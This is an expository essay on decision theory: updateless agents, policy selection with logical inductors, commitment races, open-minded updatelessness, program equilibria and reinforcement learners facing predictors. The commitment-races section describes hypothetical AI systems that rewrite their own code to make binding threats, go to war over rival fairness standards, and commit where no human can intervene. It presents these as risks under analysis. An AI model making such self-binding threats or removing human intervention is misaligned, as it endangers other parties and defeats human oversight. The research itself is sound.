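Greater predictive power can also hurt an agent when it bargains. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post, but a commenter on *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* could not find it there and claimed to have invented it.

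The human can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it predicts very well. If she writes *h*, the agent will foresee this and do best by writing 10 − *h*. She therefore writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so the agent gets the smaller share even though it is the better predictor.

She could even write 10. The agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it could write 0 and let her have the $10, but it would have no reason to. If she writes 9, the agent gets $1 by cooperating. Writing 10 is better for her than writing 9 only if she thinks the agent is more than 90% likely to write 0 when it gains nothing by doing so.

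*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the numbers may add up to at most 3. Suppose that each player chooses between 1 and 2. Writing 1 always gets the human $1. Writing 2 gets her $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent wrongly expects her to write 1 and writes 2 itself. If the agent is right with probability *p*, she does better by writing 2 when:

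**2p > 1**

The agent only has to predict slightly better than chance for her to exploit it.

Readers of that post compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver playing against God should keep going straight, since God will foresee this and swerve. One reader pointed out that a car with a rock on the accelerator would win too. Another thought prediction wasn't special, because a player who showed her number and left the room would get the same result.

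That comparison explains the payoffs, but the human has neither shown her number nor committed to it. She can safely write 9 because she has correctly predicted that the agent will adapt to her number. If the agent wrote 5 whatever number it predicted for her, and she knew this, she would write 5 too. UDT doesn't adopt this policy because it calculates her number before it evaluates what depends on its own number.

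### A mugging over a digit of pi

To avoid these losses, an agent has to be updateless about the results of its own calculations. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this, because it assigns every mathematical truth a probability of one before the agent has calculated anything. Real agents have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they know but that they have not worked out yet.

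Suppose Nesov's predictor, which never errs, uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. Before the agent has calculated anything, it gives "even" a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Once it finds that the digit is odd, that probability is zero and paying loses $100. Even a partial calculation can make paying a losing choice. If a quick check lowered the probability of "even" to 0.5%, paying would have an expected value of $50 − $99.50, a loss of $49.50.

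Dai's algorithm, UDT1, pays in the coin version because the designer gave heads and tails fixed weights. In the pi version, the world program computes the digit and gets the same answer every time it runs. The agent's uncertainty comes entirely from its mathematical intuition module, whose probabilities change as the agent calculates. UDT1 would therefore pay if it had to act before finishing the calculation, and refuse if it had time to finish.

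To be updateless about the digit, the agent needs a sensible record of what it believed before it did the sum. A logical inductor can supply one. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which programs trade shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a share is the inductor's probability for that statement. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, its probability for any provable statement approaches one.

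If no quick method predicts the distant digits of pi, an inductor that has not had time to compute a digit will learn to assign a probability of about one half that the digit is even. If it kept assigning any other probability, a program could profit in the long run by betting on how often even digits come up.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses an inductor's early probabilities as the prior of a mostly updateless agent. Let *n* be the number of steps the inductor can run before the agent has to act, and let *f*(*n*) be a much smaller number. Write P_f(n) and P_n for the inductor's probabilities at those two stages. The agent then proceeds as follows:

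1. It runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
2. It takes a list of policies, each of which is a program that reads the inductor's later probabilities and returns an act.
3. It uses P_f(n) to estimate how much utility it would get by adopting each policy, and picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor up to step *n*.
5. It gives P_n to the chosen policy and performs the act that the policy returns.

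With U for utility and E_f(n) for an expectation calculated from P_f(n), this amounts to:

**Choose the π that maximises E_f(n)(U | the agent adopts π), then perform π(P_n)**

If *f*(*n*) were the base-2 logarithm of *n*, for example, an agent with about a million steps would choose its policy after 20.

A policy in this scheme maps later beliefs to acts, whereas a policy in UDT1.1 maps observations to acts. One policy on the list is to perform the act with the highest expected utility according to P_n. When nobody predicts the agent, it can adopt that policy and get the full benefit of thinking for longer.

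In the mugging over pi, the inductor has not determined the digit by step *f*(*n*), so it assigns probability one half each to odd and even. Under these probabilities, paying when asked has an expected value of $4,950. Following P_n has an expected value of zero, because P_n will recommend refusing if the digit is odd. The agent therefore adopts the policy of paying, works out that the digit is odd, and pays $100.

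In Drescher's problem, Demski lets the predictor run an inductor too, for fewer than *n* steps but long enough to reproduce the agent's choice of policy. At step *f*(*n*), the agent can't yet calculate the forecast, but it can see that the forecast will depend on the policy it picks, so it picks one-boxing. By step *n* the agent can prove that the large box is full, but the policy still returns "one box".

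The agent can adjust its policy to the predictor's exact rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent does best to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns it almost $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in a share of the million equal to its confidence that the agent will one-box, each percentage point by which the agent lowers its probability of one-boxing costs it $10,000 and gains it only $10, so it always takes one box.

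### What policy selection solves

An agent that reasons about itself can fail at an even simpler problem, choosing between $5 and $10. If it comes to believe that taking the $10 would cost it $10, it never takes the $10 and never finds out that it was wrong. Demski's agent occasionally tries a policy picked pseudorandomly, so it eventually learns what each policy is worth and takes the $10. Its list of policies also has to grow slowly, because if the list grew too fast, the policy with the highest estimated value would tend to be one that the inductor had overestimated.

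The agent refuses to pay for the termite letter, because at step *f*(*n*) it can see that no policy changes the chance of termites.

Demski also considers an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers and will run it only if its code shows that it would. Planting is costly for the agent, but never existing would be worse. Policy selection handles this well if the agent does not yet know at step *f*(*n*) whether it exists. If the agent starts with axioms about itself, it may infer before choosing a policy that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant flowers.

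He is less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent might cooperate with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other's, so that two such agents would push each other towards full cooperation. But either could gain by cooperating slightly less, so this is not an equilibrium. The outcome might also change a lot if the agents chose their policies after different amounts of thought.

Demski thinks his method fails a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses only because it is trying out a random policy. Crossing on purpose is safe. But if the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would never cross on purpose. Any crossing would then be a trial of a random policy, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So the claim that crossing leads to an explosion would be true if it were provable.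 According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and does not cross.

Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, since *f*(*n*) grows with *n* and the early inductor eventually finds the proof too. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and one reader doubted it and suggested considering what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. Demski expected the trader to lose its money as soon as the inductor began to prove that crossing was bad.

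### When to stop and choose

Demski nevertheless calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because everything depends on *f*. The agent can still choose its policy too early or too late, and he offers no principle for finding the right moment.

To pay in a mugging over the billionth digit of pi, the agent only has to choose its policy before it has done a long calculation. To pay in a mugging over the first digit after the decimal point, it would have to choose before it could work out that pi is about 3.1. An inductor that ignorant may believe all sorts of nonsense, and the agent would use those beliefs to choose its policy for everything else too. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays over easier facts must take crazier possibilities seriously. His results also hold only in the limit as *n* grows, and a slower *f* delays the point at which the agent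 starts to behave well.

One reader suggested adding another stage, in which an even earlier inductor decides how to use the one at step *f*(*n*). A later reply pointed out that each extra stage protects the agent from learning too much but gives more power to a stage that knows very little. The reply concluded that no general solution exists, because the agent can't tell which information to ignore without already knowing a good deal about it. Demski would be surprised to find a principled rule for choosing the best moment, but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about it.

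A reader noted that an AI that chooses too early might hand control to beings that don't exist, just as the agent in the mugging gives up money for the sake of a world where the digit is even. An AI that chooses too late might miss chances to cooperate with agents that reason as it does.

Another reader proposed that the agent ignore the digit, which would be enough for the mugging. Demski answered that information does not divide neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. An agent should ask how its action should depend on each thing it might learn, and a policy specifies this.

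Demski's scheme suggests a way around a gap in UDT, which has no account of what follows from a choice. Someone outside a decision problem can imagine how different agents would fare in it. An agent inside the problem, with enough computing power, sees only how things are. If it goes back to an early stage of its own reasoning, it recovers something like the outsider's view and can compare its policies using ordinary conditional probabilities. But its view of the problem would depend on which stage it went back to, and Demski thinks none of these views is the correct one.

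The agent also can't reconsider its policy later. Demski would have preferred a method that let an agent keep thinking about which policy to follow without ever wanting to replace its way of deciding, but he thought his own approach was unlikely to lead to one.

### Is the problem fair?

*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* argues that Drescher's case seems to fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, because the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough. Two agents might both take one box but get different amounts if one reached its choice through reasoning too complicated for the predictor to follow.

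A commenter saw no reason to define fairness so that it excluded the problem, which captures part of what happens when people bargain, and argued that some theory must be able to handle it. If one theory does well in problems like Drescher's and another does well everywhere else, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the appropriate theory. This assumes that the agent can recognise the problem without doing the calculation that harms it, and that the predictor can foresee which theory the agent will use. Policy selection meets both conditions when *f* is small enough, but Demski's difficulty in choosing *f* suggests that these are strong assumptions.

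Another commenter had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT, all basically equivalent, and found that Drescher's problem fitted none of them. One of these classes consists of programs that can use an oracle to determine whether any other program will halt. The commenter had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs, whose computing power is limited.

The problem looks fairer when it is one of a long series. Suppose the predictor is a logical inductor with enough computing power to work out everything that happened in the earlier, smaller cases. It will eventually learn to predict any agent that follows a regular policy, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy matters. The original objection still applies if the agent's behaviour has no such pattern or the predictor has no earlier cases to learn from.

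### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes an informal way to think about who is predicting whom. A chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and makes a different move. The imagined game never takes place, but the real one depends on it, so Demski says the real game comes later in logical time. An agent that predicts something tries to place itself later in logical time than what it predicts.

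In Drescher's problem, the agent simulates the predictor, which places the agent after the forecast, so it concludes that it can't influence the forecast. The order is more complicated in the proof-based model. The agent can search longer proofs but the predictor has stronger axioms, so each is later than the other in one respect and can foresee it. The agent can't recognise this because its axioms are weaker.

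Logical inductors mostly remove the distinction between having stronger axioms and having more computing time, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. A predictor with little computing time can still forecast a much more powerful agent by studying how similar agents behave in smaller problems. The forecast may be wrong, because the predictor could be certain only by running the agent.

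Programmers have tried much cruder forecasts. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview with Caspar Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs read each other's code before playing. Many entrants cooperated only if their opponent's code contained text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this quite makes sense on reflection, and a program might include the text where it had no effect. But he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

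If agents learn about a game from smaller versions of it, they can treat even a single encounter as one of a series. Suppose that two players submit programs for a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. The programs run side by side and can revise their answers at every step, until a random signal stops them and their current answers count. One program starts with "cooperate" and then copies the other's previous answer. If the signal has probability *s* of coming at each step, a program that always defects against it expects:

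**3s + 1 × (1 − s) = 1 + 2s**

Two copying programs get 2 each, so always defecting does worse when *s* is below one half. The players meet only once, but their programs have time to respond to each other, much as people do in repeated games.

Game theorists know that almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect. An agent that sees its situation as a repeated game therefore still has to work out which outcome to aim for. Being later in logical time is also not always an advantage. Demski notes that in Chicken an agent in a sense wants to be earlier, as the human was when she wrote 9.

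## Two agents racing to commit first

When two agents can predict each other, either may gain by committing early and leaving the other to adapt, as the human did when she wrote 9 in the number game. The danger is that both agents commit early.

Suppose two agents have to divide 100. Each can either commit itself to demanding 70 or wait. If only one commits, it gets 70, and the other does best to accept the remaining 30. If both commit, their demands add up to 140 and they get nothing. If both wait, they split the 100 evenly. An agent's payoffs are:

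| | The other commits | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| It commits | 0 | 70 |
| It waits | 30 | 50 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other agent commits. The two options are worth:

**Commit: (1 − q) × 70 = 70 − 70q**

**Wait: q × 30 + (1 − q) × 50 = 50 − 20q**

Committing is better when 50*q* is less than 20, which means *q* is below 40%. An agent that puts *q* at 20% values committing at 56 and waiting at 46, so it commits. If the other agent starts from the same estimate, it commits too, and both get nothing. Their estimates were badly wrong, but neither agent could have found this out without first learning more about the other.

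If each agent commits with a probability of 40%, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They then clash 16% of the time, and each expects 42. Larger demands lead to more clashes and lower expected payoffs. If committing means demanding 90, it is better than waiting whenever *q* is below 80%, because an agent that waits may be left with only 10. Two agents that each commit 80% of the time clash 64% of the time, and each expects 18.

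### Why each side hurries

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how agents might be drawn into committing earlier and earlier. He considers "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, like the CDT agent that pays a blackmailer. It might still refuse to give a bully its lunch money, because giving in would invite more bullying, but at high enough stakes this consideration may not be enough. The agent that commits first can then largely control what the other does, as in Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

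Each agent wants the other to learn of its commitment before choosing, so "first" refers to something like Demski's logical time rather than clock time. If others can follow an agent's reasoning, the agent can't bluff and may be under pressure to commit before it has thought for long. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early.

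Two agents may then commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other defines it by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

These two standards can differ even in simple cases. Suppose two systems have to divide 100 litres of fuel, and one has room for 100 litres but the other for only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 litres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have used, or about 67 litres for the system with the larger tank and 33 for the other. If the system with the larger tank follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the other follows Nash, they demand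 117 litres between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might make such a stupid commitment. They would all be better off if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing before it has done so. They may therefore commit when they are less wise than we are, at least in some relevant way. He also argues that AIs may make brutal threats even though such threats are fairly rare among people. An AI can bind itself by altering its code, other agents may be able to verify the change, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. People also make such threats more often where no authority restrains them.

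Kokotajlo says he isn't sure the problem is large. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists commitment races among the dangers of rigid commitments. It adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to leave such decisions to AI agents.

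### What an agent loses by learning

An updateless agent doesn't have to back down when it finds that the other has committed. Its policy may be to demand 70 regardless, in which case a rival that predicts this does best to wait. Whether this is the best policy depends on how many rivals will adapt. Let *s* be the prior probability that the rival demands 70 whatever the agent's policy is, and suppose that any other rival predicts the policy perfectly and responds in its own interest:

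**Stand firm: (1 − s) × 70**

**Yield to a commitment: 30**

Yielding earns 30 in either case, because an adaptable rival will commit once it foresees that the agent would yield. Standing firm is the better policy if *s* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If two updateless agents both put *s* at 20%, each expects 56 from standing firm, because its prior gives the other an 80% chance of adapting. Both therefore stand firm and get nothing.

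Two exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid this outcome, since they would see that a shared policy of committing earns nothing and a shared policy of waiting earns 50 each. Agents with different programs can't assume they will choose the same policy. One may start out believing that rivals usually back down, and the other that they usually respect a particular standard of fairness. If each agent adopts the policy that looks best under its own prior, the combination may be disastrous.

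An agent could reduce the risk by learning more about its rival before it settles on a policy. But if the rival can foresee how the agent will respond to what it learns, the rival can exploit that response. Even without inspecting the rival's code, the agent may become convinced that it should yield just by guessing what the rival will do or working through the basic incentives of the game. An agent that notices this may commit immediately, on the basis of very vague opinions, to avoid discovering a reason to back down. The agent therefore faces a tradeoff between responding well to what it learns and keeping others from exploiting how it responds.

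As with Demski's policy selection, a rival could still exploit an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

As a compromise, the agent could ignore its observations but use the results of all its calculations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, though it would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi. Two agents that followed this rule might do well together, but a rival that committed before doing its calculations could still exploit them.

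It is also unclear which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that commits based on its prior gains a great deal if the prior is right but may be ruined if it is wrong. An agent that adapts to whatever it meets avoids the worst clashes, but it may gradually lose most of its resources to rivals that learn to exploit it.

### Would more capable agents avoid the clash?

Some defenders of updatelessness expect highly capable agents to avoid the race. They point out that an updateless agent has no general reason to fear information, because it can respond to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. They also think agents much more intelligent than people would foresee a mutually destructive outcome and find a way to avoid it.

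The first point is correct, but it doesn't determine which responses the earlier self would have wanted. Depending on its prior, an agent may judge that it should or shouldn't adjust its demand to what it learns about a rival, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Two agents can therefore both learn freely, respond as their earlier selves would have wished, and still make incompatible demands.

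Intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the agent improves. A stronger Go program finds it easier to beat a human, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy. More capable agents can devise better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more at the other's expense. They may still coordinate well, but showing this requires an argument about bargaining in particular, not just general confidence in superintelligence.

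*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offers such an argument. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the paper, capable agents are under little time pressure because each can think for as long as it likes before simulating the other. It concludes that they should choose their demands without simulating each other, and commit to punishing any overlap between those demands in proportion to its size.

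In its example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Writing *x* for the share that each side ends up with and *d* for the share that each demanded, this gives:

**x = (100 − d) − ½(d − x), so x = 200 − 3d**

Two sides that each demand 51 get 47 each. If both demanded 55, they would get 35 each, and if both demanded 70, they would get nothing, as in the original game. Under this rule, small misjudgements still leave both sides with something. The extra half point of punishment is needed because, without it, a side could demand 70 in the hope that the other would give in, knowing that it would get at least 49.

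A few days after publication, an update to the post described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception, under which it yields to any rival that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. The agent loses nothing by adding it, since such a rival cannot have been responding to the exception, and it avoids some pointless fights. But if capable agents all add the exception, an agent that makes itself immovable without thinking wins, and the race may start again. A commenter argued that refusing an unfair demand still punishes the rival's earlier decision to become immovable. An FDT agent refuses blackmail by the same reasoning, which works only if the rival's decision depended on a forecast of the refusal.

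An agent can deter an unfair demand by refusing it only some of the time. If the agent accepts 30 with probability *a*, a rival that demands 70 expects 70*a*, which is less than the 50 from an even split when *a* is below 5/7. If the agent accepted 70% of the time, the rival would expect 49, so a rival that could predict this would prefer to split evenly. Against a rival that would not lower its demand, the agent would fight only 30% of the time. However, both sides have to regard the even split as fair, which Kokotajlo's two systems would not.

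### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility it had never considered. Its prior gave this possibility no probability, so the agent can't use ordinary updating to decide what to do. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose that the agent work out which prior it should have started with, had it been aware of the possibility, and switch to the policy that looks best from that prior. A "closed-minded" agent would keep to its original plan.

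They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move. A "normal" predictor foresees her policy perfectly, so it dares if she would swerve in response and swerves if she would dare. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first Alice knows only of normal predictors, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects a payoff of 0.

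The predictor then dares, which she had thought impossible. It occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare whatever she does. Let *c* be the probability that she now thinks she should have given to meeting a crazy predictor. From the revised prior, her policies are worth:

**Dare whatever happens: −10c**

**Swerve if the predictor dares: −1**

Alice should swerve if *c* is above 10%. If she thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves, whereas a closed-minded Alice would dare and crash.

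Alice is still updateless because she uses the predictor's move only to add a possibility to her prior, not as evidence about which kind of predictor she has met. If she put *c* at 5%, she would keep daring, since that policy loses only 0.5 on average. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. This one didn't, so it must be crazy and she is about to crash. She is in much the same position as the man who takes the box with the bomb.

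Her open-mindedness makes her commitment less credible. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. At *c* = 50%, this loss of credibility lowers her average payoff by 0.5, while avoiding crashes with crazy predictors raises it by 4.5. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't always both follow the best policy from its revised prior and be safe from rivals who exploit its growing awareness. They describe a variant that revises its plan only when no rival could profit from the change. In this game the variant would keep daring, so Macé and colleagues prefer the version that rivals can sometimes exploit.

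A reader objected that in ordinary Chicken an agent loses value by being able to revoke its commitments, and that a cautious agent should allow for strange opponents from the start. The reply was that an agent can give some probability to "all my hypotheses are wrong", but still has to decide what to do when a specific new hypothesis occurs to it.

In a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo raised a more serious difficulty, which is that agents could race to influence what others become aware of. By behaving in an unexpected, extreme way, an agent might cause its rivals to add extreme agents to their priors and then back down. The response was that a rival who had known about such agents all along would also have backed down, so open-mindedness makes nobody more vulnerable than full awareness would. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but the race remains, since even fully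 aware agents would give others a reason to behave like crazy predictors.

An open-minded agent might also want to stop revising its policy. Macé and colleagues mention that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. They leave open how an agent should choose its revised prior, although that choice determines whether Alice swerves.

### Programs that read each other

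The commitments so far have been unconditional. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless because the other player will defect. Agents that can read each other's source code can instead commit to cooperating only with programs that will cooperate in return.

Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such commitments in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and returns an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already shown in the 1980s that this arrangement allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

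The simplest example, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 3. Two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If one of them submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes the two defect. Two separate programmers would be unlikely to write identical code unless they had agreed on it beforehand.

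An obvious improvement is to simulate the opponent and do whatever it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. A program called εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its act. Each simulation may start another, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without simulating anything, and the cooperation passes back up the chain. As with the copying programs that a random signal could stop, an opponent gains nothing by always defecting if ε is below one half. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing if ε is small.

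### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that search for proofs about each other. They cooperate with opponents whose code differs from their own, but never with an opponent that defects. A later version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof of up to *k* symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it if its proof system proves only true statements.

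It is less obvious what DupocBot does against a copy of itself. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other will cooperate only if it finds a proof first. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which kept Demski's agent from crossing the troll's bridge:

1. Let C be the claim that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. If C has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, so C will be true.
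3. The proof system can check this reasoning, so it can prove "if C is provable, C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove C.

The original theorem places no limit on the length of the proof, so programs with limited time need a bounded version of it. With such a version and a large enough *k*, both copies find the proof and cooperate. This is also a program equilibrium, because each player gets 2 and could get 3 only by defecting while the other cooperates, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

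Different proof-based programs mostly cooperate with each other too, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* reports. This makes them much more useful than CliqueBot to players who haven't agreed on a program in advance.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles a case that earlier work had left open, in which DupocBot plays CupodBot, a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. DupocBot defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same exchange turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore choose opposite acts, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because nobody can exploit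 it. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for a particular proof system and checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### When the code is partly hidden

Agents may be unable or unwilling to show their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises this as a practical objection to conditional commitments. Duclaux and colleagues therefore consider programs that receive only a belief about their opponent, which could come from testing the opponent or knowing who built it.

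They prove that partial information of this kind is worthless if each player could change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. For example, if a player can test the other's program on only a few inputs, the other player can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects in the real game. If both players can always do this, pure program equilibria can produce only outcomes that were already stable without programs, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, greater transparency increased the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation when the more successful programs spread through a population. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in games of this kind.

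Even agents that can read each other's commitments may lack other information. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and can fight over it, but fighting destroys 20 and leaves 80 for the winner. A knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. B thinks the two are equally likely. A strong A expects 64 from fighting and a weak A expects 16. If B offers 64, A always accepts and B keeps 36. If B offers 16, only a weak A accepts, and B expects ½ × 84 + ½ × 16 = 50. B therefore offers 16, and they fight half the time.

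A strong A might prevent the fight by proving its strength, but the proof might also show B where A's defences are weak. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) analyse commitments to reveal private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. For example, A could reveal its strength only to a program that will then offer A 70 and not use the information to attack. A would get 70 instead of 64, and B would get 30 instead of 16. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which such commitments let agents reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, and show how to implement the commitments as programs.

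### Which equilibrium?

Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pair of acts that is stable in the original game remains stable when each player submits a program that always performs its act. So in the division of 100, a program that always demands 70 and one that always waits are in equilibrium, just as those two acts are when the players can't read each other's code.

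According to a "folk theorem" for program games, an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the other could force it down to. An agent in the division game gets at least 30 by waiting, so programs that can share a random number can reach any average division between 70–30 and 30–70 in equilibrium.

Unlike players who want to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, these agents have no obvious outcome to aim for. Suppose they may also agree on a division of 60 and 40. A submits a program that takes 60 if it can prove that B's program will accept 40, and otherwise demands 70. B submits the same program with the roles reversed. Neither program will accept 40, so neither finds a proof, and both demand 70 and get nothing. The designers now face the original problem when they choose their programs, and whoever can publish an uncompromising program first still has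 the advantage.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies a way to limit the damage without first settling who deserves what. Each program has a default and specifies an outcome it would accept in place of a bad default. If all the programs specify the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. Two programs that would both have demanded 70 could each specify an even split and get 50 instead of nothing.

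If every program included this clause, demanding 70 by default would always be worth 20 more than waiting:

**Demand 70: (1 − q) × 70 + q × 50 = 70 − 20q**

**Wait: (1 − q) × 50 + q × 30 = 50 − 20q**

Both agents would then have a default demand of 70 but end up with 50 each. But if one program specified an even split and the other specified 60–40, both agents would fall back on their defaults and get nothing.

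## Trained AI systems facing predictors

Developers usually train AI systems rather than program a decision theory into them. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the system tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour the acts that earned more. If such a system plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times, whether it learns to take one box depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts, which the usual description of the problem doesn't specify.

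If the predictor forecasts the act itself with 99% accuracy, the learner finds the million in 99% of the rounds when it takes one box and 1% of the rounds when it takes both. Its average reward approaches $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. A learner that tracks the average reward for each act will therefore learn to take one box.

Suppose the learner chooses at random, taking only the large box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but can't foresee the outcome, so it makes its forecast by an independent draw with the same probabilities. It therefore fills the large box with probability *p*, whatever the learner does in that round.

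| Chance of taking one box | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | – | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in every row, so the learner keeps lowering *p*, and its average earnings fall to $1,000. It ends up acting like a CDT agent, although it was never taught anything about causes.

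Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think the more realistic predictor for AI is one that draws its prediction independently from the agent's action probabilities. A program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities. They point out that if the predictor instead forecasts the act itself, the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning.

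A learner with a long memory may take some time to drift toward two-boxing. Suppose it plays 100 rounds with *p* at 90% and then 100 rounds with *p* at 10%. If it pools all 200 rounds, one-boxing averages $820,000 and two-boxing averages $181,000, even though two-boxing paid more in each period. The pooled figures make one-boxing look better than it was because the learner mostly took one box when the predictor was mostly filling it. Once the policy stops changing, new rounds outweigh the old ones and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead again.

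Many training methods adjust the probabilities of acts directly instead of storing an average for each, but the simplest of them make the same mistake. Write V(*p*) for the average over all rounds, which is $1,000 + $999,000*p*. Raising *p* replaces some two-boxing with one-boxing, and it also makes the predictor fill the box more often:

**dV/dp = −$1,000 + $1,000,000 = $999,000**

The usual update compares the rewards of acts the learner sampled under its current policy. This comparison includes the −$1,000 but not the $1,000,000, so the update moves *p* in the wrong direction.

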